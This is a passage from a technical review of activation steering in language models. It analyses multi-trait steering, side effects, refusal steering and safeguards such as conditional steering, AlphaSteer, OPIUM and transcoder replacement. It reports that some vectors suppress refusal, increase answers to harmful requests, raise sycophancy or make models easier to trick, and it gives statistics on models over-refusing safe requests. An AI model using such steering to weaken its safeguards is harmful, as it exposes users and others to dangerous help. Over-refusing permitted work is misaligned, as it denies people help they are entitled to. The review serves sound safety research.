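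We should also expect token scores to vary under some useful controls. A vector that makes text more formal should raise the score of "regarding" in one sentence and "purchase" in another. Hoang and colleagues did not score any such behaviour, so their results are stronger evidence against predicting individual tokens from a latent's label than against steering in general. The results also limit what we can infer from Mueller and colleagues' sums, which concern four broad concepts. A latent could change the past-tense reading by the same amount in every sentence while its effect on everything else varied.

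### Steering several traits at once

Controlling a real assistant may mean adjusting several traits together. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) tried to control five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B when it acts as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on SAE latents and used the probe's weights wⱼ to form a steering vector, v = Σ wⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the direction of latent j. The model then worked through 50 scenarios in which it could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question.

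Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector at strength 2 cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. But the vectors for other traits also made the model ask fewer questions. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d.

| Vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
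| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along one axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. The table only partly supports this, because the autonomy and deference vectors raised tool use more than they raised autonomy. The table has no column for deference because Yap measured it as the exact opposite of autonomy, so any vector that raised one had to lower the other equally.

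The autonomy measure also has a flaw that affects the two largest numbers. It counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, even if it does nothing at all. According to Yap, the persistence and risk-calibration vectors suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. At the setting Yap reports for risk calibration, the model made no tool call in 70% of scenarios, compared with 38% before steering. The two vectors may therefore have scored 1.29 for autonomy mostly by stopping the model from acting.

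The remaining three vectors did make the model act more and ask less, but not all in the same way. At the best settings, 48% of tool calls under the autonomy vector ran code, while 88% under the tool-use vector were web searches. Yap built the deference vector from examples of high deference minus examples of low deference, yet adding it made the model less deferential. Nobody could have predicted that reversal from how much two vectors overlap.

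The five vectors were almost at right angles, with no cosine above 0.086. Yap infers that several distinct changes to the activations lead to the same behaviour. But the vectors come from four different layers, and a cosine between vectors at different layers is hard to interpret. Two random directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions would also be almost at right angles, typically with a cosine of about 0.02. Only the tool use and risk calibration vectors come from the same layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Both made the model ask less, though probably for different reasons.

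### When overlapping vectors cause small side effects

Vectors that overlap a lot can have surprisingly small side effects. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for both ends of the Big Five personality traits from psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Several pairs of vectors overlap substantially, although the paper describes the vectors as approximately orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and 0.60 between nervous and careless.

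Feng and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the nervous vector alone and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. At strength 2, nervousness rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness rose from 2.8 to 18.2, so the side effect was 18% as large as the intended effect. The percentage was higher at strength 1, where nervousness rose by 32.6 points and carelessness by 7.7, or 24% as much.

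Given the cosine between the nervous and careless vectors, we would expect the nervous vector to raise carelessness much more than it did. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding twice the nervous vector moves the activation 1.2 times as far along the careless direction as adding the careless vector once. But twice the nervous vector raised carelessness by only 15 points, compared with 81 for the careless vector at strength 1. The carelessness must come mostly from the part of the careless vector that the nervous vector lacks, or something else in the nervous vector must counteract it.

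In another test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate one from −1 to 2. At the layer they normally steer, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Across five layers, extraversion changed on average about a ninth as much as agreeableness. Extraversion rose with compassion at every layer, so the traits are slightly dependent, although Feng and colleagues call them causally independent.

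Their results, which are for dense vectors, also agree with Mueller and colleagues' on additivity. The inventive vector alone raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. For the two intended traits, adding the separate effects predicts scores of 88.2 for inventiveness and 45.4 for nervousness, and the actual scores were 87.9 and 44.8. This is an easy test, though, because the inventive vector hardly affects nervousness or carelessness. A harder test would use two vectors that each have large side effects on the same trait.

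### Making steering vectors orthogonal

An obvious way to reduce interference is to remove the overlap between vectors before using them, which is called orthogonalisation. The simplest version keeps one vector, v₁, and subtracts from the other whatever points along it. For vectors of length one,

v₂′ = v₂ − (v₁ · v₂)v₁

The new vector, v₂′, is at right angles to v₁. If each trait depends only on the model's activation along the direction that steers it, adding v₂′ no longer changes the first trait.

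The new vector is also weaker. If the cosine between the original vectors is c, adding v₂′ moves the activation only 1 − c² as far along v₂ as before, which is 44% for calm and dependable, whose cosine is 0.75. Rescaling v₂′ to length one raises this only to 66%. Turning both vectors away from each other by the same angle until they are orthogonal changes v₂ less, because each vector keeps a cosine of 0.91 with its original. For nervous and careless, the simple version would lose 36% of the movement along the nervous vector to remove a side effect that was already much smaller than expected from the cosine.

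Orthogonalisation can even add a side effect to a vector that had none. Suppose later layers read calm along (1, 0) and dependability along (0, 1). The examples used to find the calm vector happened to be dependable too, so that vector is (0.8, 0.6). The dependability vector is correctly (0, 1). Making it orthogonal to the calm vector changes it to (−0.48, 0.64), so adding it now also reduces calm.

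| Vector | Change in calm | Change in dependability |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, as found | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Dependable, as found | 0 | 1 |
| Calm, after removing dependable | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dependable, after removing calm | −0.48 | 0.64 |

Subtracting the dependable vector from the calm one repairs the calm vector. Subtracting in the other order leaves the calm vector as bad as before and makes the dependable vector reduce calm. Both orders produce a pair at right angles, so a developer can't tell from the two vectors alone which order is right.

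A related technique uses the dimensions that several trait vectors share. In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed one direction for each of the Big Five traits and found that a few dimensions account for over 95% of the variation among the five directions. To remove noise, they project each direction onto these shared dimensions before steering, and they report that steering this way did not harm fluency or general ability.

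The projected trait vectors are generally not at right angles to each other, even though the shared dimensions are. Five vectors can span at most five dimensions, so it is not surprising that they share a small subspace. But if that subspace has fewer than five dimensions, at least one of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others, and adding these vectors cannot set all five traits independently. Projection can also make vectors more alike. For example, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine of 0.28, but become identical if we keep only the first coordinate because it accounts for most of their length.

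Two vectors can interact when a developer adds both, even if they are at right angles and each changes only one trait on its own, because later layers are not linear. Suppose a unit in a later layer adds the readings for two traits, subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero. Raising either reading alone from 0 to 1 leaves the unit's output at 0, but raising both gives 0.5. Any effect the unit has on the text therefore appears only when the developer steers both traits.

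Layers also usually rescale their input to a standard size. If an activation has length 10, adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to it increases the total length to 14.1. After rescaling, every existing reading falls to 71% of its original value, including those for traits unrelated to the added vector. Adding a second vector of the same length, at right angles to both, reduces those readings to 58% of their original values and weakens the effect of the first vector.

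Mueller and colleagues' sums suggest that such interactions were small for the pairs of latents they steered, but a developer who adds more vectors has more combinations to check. If the effects of five vectors add up, the developer can measure each vector alone and predict the effect of any mixture at those strengths. If pairs interact, the developer also has to measure the ten possible pairs.

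## Side effects of steering and methods for limiting them

The experiments on personality and agent behaviour measured a few chosen traits. A developer also needs to know whether steering makes a model worse at arithmetic, more biased or more likely to help with dangerous requests. Several teams have used standard tests to check steered models for such changes, and others have built safeguards to limit them.

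### Side effects of steering with latents

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic tests. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 of the latents that Templeton and colleagues had found, all related to social biases or political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, none of them reduced the model's accuracy much on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply.

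Even within the safe range, Anthropic could not always predict a latent's effects from the texts that activate it. Turning a latent for awareness of gender bias up from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% but also increased age bias by 13%. A latent for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration itself increased it by only 3.9%. Anti-abortion and anti-immigration views often go together in American politics, so the model may have learned to infer one from the other, and the SAE may not be at fault. Broad effects can also be welcome. Two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the main test.

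O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, found larger side effects. To make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests, they clamped a refusal-promoting latent at a high value. They compared this with a safety instruction in the prompt, and with attention steering, which makes parts of the model attend more to that instruction. The figures in the table are percentages, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

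| | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Latent clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Latent clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

A model steered to refuse predictably turns down some safe requests too, but its lower accuracy on maths problems is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no case where the model refused a test question; it gave more wrong answers. The latent's connection to safety doesn't seem to be the cause either, since amplifying an unrelated latent for philosophy could do even more damage. With that latent amplified, the model wrote that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying a refusal latent in Llama 3.1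 8B also lowered its scores. However, the main experiment used a small SAE, with 24,576 latents, on an early layer, and a larger SAE might contain more precise latents.

Using several latents at once doesn't avoid the problem. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a description such as "be funny" into settings for a few latents. They asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions in each of 14 styles, and had a language model score how well the answers fitted the style, out of 5.

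| | Style, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Style, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting offers the best balance. This slightly overrates prompting, which raised the larger model's style score by only 0.02, and a method that changes almost nothing will have few side effects. The smaller model's results are better evidence against Auto Steer. Steering combined with a prompt changed the style more than steering alone but reduced accuracy less, so the loss of accuracy can't be due only to answering in an unusual style.

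### Side effects of dense vectors

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest safety test of dense methods. Its 18 datasets cover refusal, bias, hallucination, social behaviour such as sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The team tested five methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Three use difference-in-means directions and two use principal components.

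They steered each model to reduce bias or hallucination, and then measured everything else. They also included interventions that suppress refusal, to find out what else changes when a model loses it. If y is a model's score on a dataset before steering and y′ is its score afterwards, then

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² )

where the average covers all the datasets outside the target. Improvements count as much as losses. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so changing one of 16 scores by 40 points and leaving the rest alone gives an entanglement of 10 points, the same as changing all 16 by 10.

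Suppressing refusal affected almost every other behaviour, and most consistently made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Successful reductions in hallucination usually had few side effects, but steering Gemma and Llama not to contradict the text they were given caused large swings in bias and political views. Gemma's political views shifted to the left and Llama's to the right.

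Across all targets, social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed most, by more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points, so a developer who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

Siu and colleagues also divide each method's effectiveness by its entanglement, and about half of the resulting ratios for bias are above 4. These ratios make the side effects look too small because the two quantities are on different scales. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, while entanglement is measured in percentage points. If a model already scores 90% on a bias test, a rise of 1 point closes a tenth of the gap, so effectiveness is 0.1. If entanglement is 0.02, the ratio is 5, although the typical side effect is 2 points, twice the intended effect.

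Steering may appear to have its intended effect when it does not. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as expected in models that had only been pretrained, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. This difference was not visible in the overall bias score.

### Whether latents or dense vectors are cleaner

None of these studies compared latents with dense vectors, and their results don't show that dense vectors have smaller side effects. O'Brien and Sprejer found large losses in maths and knowledge with latents, while SteeringSafety found small changes in reasoning with dense vectors. These results aren't directly comparable because O'Brien and colleagues pushed their latent until the model refused over 90% of harmful requests, while Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's ordinary predictions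 too much.

A fair comparison of two steering vectors would adjust their strengths until both changed the target by the same amount, then compare the side effects. If one vector has half the side effects of the other at equal strength but only a third of the effect on the target, it is still the worse choice, because it has to be three times as strong to match the other's effect.

In the one close match in O'Brien and colleagues' table, attention steering and steering with the latent at 10 both made the model refuse about 91% of harmful requests. Steering with the latent caused fewer refusals of safe requests, but the two methods lowered MMLU and GSM8K scores by almost the same amount. So at equal effect, steering with the latent was somewhat more selective than one method that doesn't use disentangled features, though that method doesn't use a dense vector either.

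### Rejecting vectors that change too much

The simplest safeguard is the rule Siu and colleagues used to reject settings. For every combination of layer and strength, they ran the steered and unsteered models on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. They compared the models' next-token probabilities at the end of each prompt using the KL divergence, and rejected the combination if the average was above 0.1. The divergence is roughly 0.1 when a token's probability falls from 90% to 72% and another token takes up the difference.

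This filter often cut entanglement by more than half, but it also made steering less effective on hallucination. Like the KL penalty that kept bad medical advice from leading to general harmfulness, it needs no list of behaviours to protect, but it depends on the choice of prompts.

A filter based on everyday instructions won't detect a vector that changes only the model's answers to dangerous requests. An average can also hide rare failures. A vector that causes a divergence of 1.8 on one prompt in twenty and none on the others has an average of 0.09, so it passes. The filter also checks only the first token of the answer, so it can miss changes later in the text.

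### Steering only some prompts

Another way to limit side effects is to steer only when necessary. In conditional steering, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, a developer uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, for example one that promotes refusal. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that needs it. The model then follows this rule:

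h′ = h + αv if the cosine between the prompt's activation and c is above a threshold, and h′ = h otherwise

The developer has to choose a threshold, whether to steer above or below it, and the layer where the model checks the condition. Lee and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on these choices.

When Siu and colleagues replaced their KL filter with such a condition, steering affected most targets about as much as it did with no safeguard, and with much less entanglement. The condition worked badly for bias, because the prompts in the bias tests looked too much like ordinary instructions and the condition was met too often. It also doesn't reduce side effects on prompts that meet it. When Llama was steered this way against one kind of hallucination, it became far more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

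Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the threshold with a matrix Δ that computes the steering vector from the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and close to a fixed refusal vector r for malicious ones. To get the zero, they collect the activations of many harmless prompts as the columns of a matrix H, and look for directions u at right angles to all of them. They find these from the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, then

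0 = uᵀHHᵀu = ‖Hᵀu‖²

The entries of Hᵀu are the dot products of u with the harmless activations. Their squares add up to zero, so every one of them is zero. Sheng and colleagues put all such eigenvectors, each of length one, into the columns of a matrix U and define

P = UUᵀ and Δ = MP

where M is a matrix they have yet to choose. For any harmless activation h in the collection, Uᵀh = 0, so Ph = 0 and Δh = 0 whatever M is. They are then free to choose M to bring Δh as close as possible to r for the malicious prompts, using regularised least squares.

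For example, suppose a layer has three dimensions and the third coordinate is zero for every harmless prompt. Then P keeps the third coordinate and sets the other two to zero. If a malicious prompt has the activation (2, 1, 1), P changes it to (0, 0, 1), which M then turns into r.

With enough data, this exact solution no longer works. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, no nonzero vector can be at right angles to 4,096 linearly independent activations. Once activations from harmless prompts span the space, HHᵀ has no zero eigenvalues, P is zero, and the method doesn't steer any prompts, even malicious ones. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. These belong to low-variance directions, along which harmless activations have only small components.

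Harmless prompts then receive a small amount of steering instead of none, and the amount depends on how large the third coordinate is for malicious prompts. If this coordinate is typically 0.1 for harmless prompts and 1 for malicious ones, harmless prompts receive a tenth of the refusal vector. But if it is only 0.2 for malicious prompts, M has to multiply it by five to reach r, and harmless prompts receive half of the refusal vector.

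AlphaSteer is closer to conditional steering than it looks. Because the target for every malicious prompt is the same vector r, the least-squares solution always has the form

Δh = (w · h) r

for some vector w. The method adds the same refusal vector every time and adjusts only the strength. In effect, w is a linear probe for malicious prompts that ignores the directions harmless prompts use most.

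Sheng and colleagues tested the method on prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests. They measured usefulness as the average score on four tests, which covered safe questions that sound dangerous, general instructions and two sets of maths problems. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

| | Attacks refused (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) | Usefulness (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) |
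|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 / 21 / 25 | 67 / 78 / 64 |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 / 100 / 99 | 29 / 20 / 2 |
| Conditional steering | 81 / 67 / 73 | 30 / 30 / 25 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98 | 67 / 76 / 62 |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the models' usefulness. Conditional steering did badly mainly because all three models scored zero on both sets of maths problems. Sheng and colleagues say that its rule misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. A different threshold might have avoided this, but the result shows that conditional steering can fail on a kind of prompt that nobody thought to exempt. AlphaSteer has a similar weakness in principle, because its guarantee covers only prompts like those in H.

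Both methods separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than separating refusal from anything else inside the model. This works because nobody wants refusals on harmless prompts. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to make a model warmer without making it more sycophantic, because the warmth and the sycophancy would appear on the same prompts.

### Repairing the vector

Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, keep a single vector for all prompts but change its direction. They start with a difference-in-means vector v₀ that has the desired effect and a bad side effect, such as making the model answer more harmful requests. They choose one set of prompts on which the vector should work as before, and another on which the model should behave as if nobody had steered it. Then they adjust v to minimise

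‖z(v) − z(v₀)‖² on the first set + λ‖z(v) − z(0)‖² on the second set

where z(v) is the activation at a later layer when they steer with v. After every step they rescale v to its original length. The procedure takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights, and for the experiments on harmful requests it needed only 32 prompts of each kind.

The two terms conflict. If the vector had the same effect on later layers for every prompt, the best compromise would be the original effect scaled down by a factor of 1/(1 + λ). The method can do better only to the extent that the vector affects the two kinds of prompt differently.

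In one test, a vector that made Qwen2.5 7B more corrigible also raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM returned that share to about its unsteered level and kept the gain in corrigibility. Removing the vector's overlap with a refusal vector did not fully restore safety in Qwen, and in Llama it weakened the intended effect. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that the part of a vector that damages safety contributes little to the intended effect, and that constrained optimisation can remove it. Both results suggest that a developer can reduce a known side effect considerably without an SAE.

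A second test began with a vector that promotes refusal, and tried to stop it from causing refusals of harmless requests.

| | Harmless requests answered in full, Qwen | Harmful requests answered, Qwen | Harmless requests answered in full, Llama | Harmful requests answered, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.3% | 32.5% | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% | 39.0% | 15.3% |
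| OPIUM | 61.3% | 27.5% | 41.0% | 20.3% |

The Llama results are what we would expect from a weaker vector. If the effects are proportional to strength, halving the original refusal vector would give 41.4% and 20.3%, almost exactly OPIUM's scores. With OPIUM, Qwen answered more harmless requests than it had without steering, which weakening the vector can't achieve. But OPIUM also lost almost three-quarters of the improvement in safety.

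Aravindan and colleagues point out that a developer has to repeat the procedure for every new vector, and that the two sets of prompts must represent separable goals. In their example, a vector makes a model answer in another language. If the protected prompts teach the model to refuse exactly as it would without steering, they also push it back towards English.

### Replacing the layer

*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the part of the model that receives the steering vector, using a three-step method called Supervised Transcoder Replacement. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its own input it imitates one of the model's MLPs, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

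1. Put a transcoder in place of the MLP at the steering layer, and freeze the rest of the model.
2. Train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. With steering on, the model should show more of the target behaviour, but its predictions on a set of protected prompts should match those of the original, unsteered model. With steering off, its predictions should match the original on all the training texts, including general ones.
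3. Freeze the transcoder, discard the temporary vector, and compute a new steering vector for the transcoder's latents by any standard method. The vector may change only 256 latents out of 65,536 or more.

The training loss sums one term for each requirement in the second step, and the terms that compare predictions use the KL divergence. Any vector fitted later can benefit from this protection, even if its fitting method has no safeguard of its own.

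In the experiments, the target was corrigibility and the protected prompts were harmful requests from one public collection. Yu and colleagues then tested the models on 1,073 harmful requests from three other collections. The table gives the results for difference-in-means vectors, all at the same nominal strength.

| | Corrigibility, original | Harmful requests answered, original | Corrigibility, transcoder | Harmful requests answered, transcoder |
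|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, unsteered | 77.1% | 11.4% | 78.5% | 10.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, steered | 80.3% | 45.9% | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 76.7% | 17.2% | 79.3% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 83.2% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, unsteered | 73.2% | 10.9% | 78.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, steered | 81.5% | 32.8% | 84.1% | 12.3% |

The reduction in harmful answers is large, but some of the gain in corrigibility came from installing the transcoder, which raised the larger Gemma model's score by 5 points before any steering. Steering at the same strength then added less than it did in the original models. In the smaller Gemma, it added 1.0 point instead of 3.2.

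Steering raised corrigibility by different amounts, which we can roughly correct for by dividing the increase in harmful answers by the increase in corrigibility. In the larger Gemma, each point of corrigibility gained came with a 2.6-point increase in harmful answers in the original model and a 0.2-point increase with the transcoder. In the smaller Gemma, the increases were 10.8 and 3.5 points, although the 3.5 is based on a very small gain in corrigibility. Steering Llama with the transcoder slightly reduced harmful answers. The transcoder therefore still seems to add fewer harmful answers for the same gain in corrigibility.

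This is the closest thing here to a comparison between dense and sparse steering at equal effect, but it doesn't show that sparsity made the difference, because only the transcoder had been trained to protect refusal. Yu and colleagues also tried OPIUM vectors, which do include this protection, in the original models. These reduced harmful answers to 17.4% in Llama, about the unsteered level, but only to 38.9% in the smaller Gemma. Training a whole layer therefore protected Gemma much better than training one vector. A dense replacement layer with the same training might have done as well as the sparse one.

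The protection covers only the behaviours Yu and colleagues listed. The general texts constrain the model only when steering is off, so nothing in the training discourages a steered model from becoming worse at maths or less funny. A short list can also miss side effects within a behaviour it names. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to attempts to trick them. Someone who had listed only "refuses harmful requests" and tested it with plainly harmful ones would have missed this side effect.

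### Forecasting side effects

A developer could make a better list if they knew in advance which behaviours a vector is likely to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this for 67 behaviours, from concision to recognising harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They first measured the side effects. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were computed for. They then steered with each vector at five strengths, producing about 128,000 answers per model, and had a language model score every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

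On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of usable strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in side effects. But when the researchers removed this pattern, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged.

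The side effects between two behaviours often depended on which one was steered. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like these. A measure of similarity between two steering vectors cannot predict these opposite effects, because its value is the same in both directions. The cosine between vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure explained 23%.

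Developers sometimes judge whether a steering vector is safe by checking whether it overlaps with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlap explains changes in how often models answer harmful requests. However, Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

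Their own forecast uses different directions for causing a behaviour and for detecting it. They run the unsteered model on one or two thousand texts, and fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer. They also train a linear probe rⱼ at the later layer for each behaviour j. The forecast effect of steering with vᵢ on behaviour j is

(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The side effects of two steering vectors on each other's behaviours can have opposite signs. Suppose W changes nothing, the vector and probe for thoroughness are both (1, 0), and the vector for disclosing uncertainty is (−0.3, 1), with a probe of (0.5, 0.9). Steering towards thoroughness then raises disclosure by 0.5, but steering towards disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.3.

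To test the method, Ong and colleagues forecast each vector's effects on other behaviours without using its measured side effects, and repeated the exercise for each affected behaviour. They left out behaviours that the probes could not detect well. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Repeating the measurements on different prompts gave correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, so random error explains little of the shortfall. Better predictions of how activations change wouldn't help much, because the correlations were only 0.27 to 0.45 even when the researchers steered the model and applied the probes to the result.

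For the tenth of side effects that the method forecast to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at forecasting size. Each behaviour's usual sensitivity to steering was a better guide to which side effects would be largest, but estimating that sensitivity requires measurements from other vectors.

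These forecasts can help a developer decide what to test, but they aren't accurate enough to use for cancelling a side effect in advance. To cancel a change in sycophancy, as in the warmth example, the developer needs to know both its direction and its size. If a developer corrects for a forecast rise of 0.2 points and the real change is a fall of 0.2, the correction doubles the side effect. It is much better to base corrections on measured effects, especially since Mueller and colleagues found that these add up and Ong and colleagues found that they are roughly proportional to steering strength.

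Some of the measurements are uncertain. A second language model agreed closely with the scores, but human raters who didn't know which answers were steered reproduced the expected ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) takes a similar approach to latents, using statistics from before steering to predict how consistent a latent's effect will be and how widely it will disturb other latents. This avoids having to name each behaviour in advance, but disturbing a latent doesn't necessarily change behaviour in a way anyone would notice.

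## Whether control carries over to new situations

A steering vector can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. Suppose a vector for honesty raises a model's honesty score by 3 points on two-thirds of prompts and lowers it by 1.5 points on the rest. The score rises by 1.5 points on average, so a developer who checked only the average would miss that a third of the answers had become less honest.

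Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first systematic test of how often this happens. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as sycophancy or corrigibility. One of the two answers to each question shows the behaviour, and the model's propensity is

m = (logit of the answer that shows the behaviour) − (logit of the other answer)

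They added a difference-in-means vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, plotted m against the strength and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. A slope of 2 means that m rises by 2 for each unit of strength, and a negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

In both models tested, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, steerability varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions.

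Some of the variation depended on how the question labelled its answers. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 by strengthening the behaviour, but also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.5 relative to "No". The slope is then 2 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and −1 when "No" does. The vector mostly makes the model say yes, although its average slope of 0.5 looks like that of a weak but working vector. Tan and colleagues found such biases towards "Yes" or "No" and towards the letters A or B, although they had balanced the labels in the examples. The preferred label differed between behaviours, and for many behaviours most of the variation remained unexplained.

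In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 behaviours. Steering moved m the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. These percentages include every negative change, however small, so they overstate how often steering would change an answer for the worse.

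Rewriting the example prompts didn't help. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, some with added instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour from different formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet performed about equally well on average. But they weren't interchangeable. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that they often succeeded on different questions, and that for some pairs of formats the successes were negatively correlated.

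### Changed prompts and tasks

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under an ordinary prompt and applied them when the system prompt or the user told the model to show or avoid the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Behaviours that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy, but steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this loss, since it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect.

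Steering vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

A change of task can matter more than a change of prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025) used descriptions of 406 fictional characters to find a direction for each of the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. Steering reliably changed which statements about extraversion the model chose from a list, but it had little effect on open-ended writing or when the prompt contained more context. The control did not carry over even though the five directions were nearly at right angles. This is also a reason to be cautious about multiple-choice tests like those of Tan and Braun.

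Similarity between vectors also does not reliably predict which ones will transfer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue planted in the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors from every dataset tested worked on a set of hard science questions, including one that did not point in the same direction as the others. That vector came from an earlier layer, however, so the comparison is hard to interpret. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the vectors were moderately similar but had no effect.

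### Broad traits and exact words

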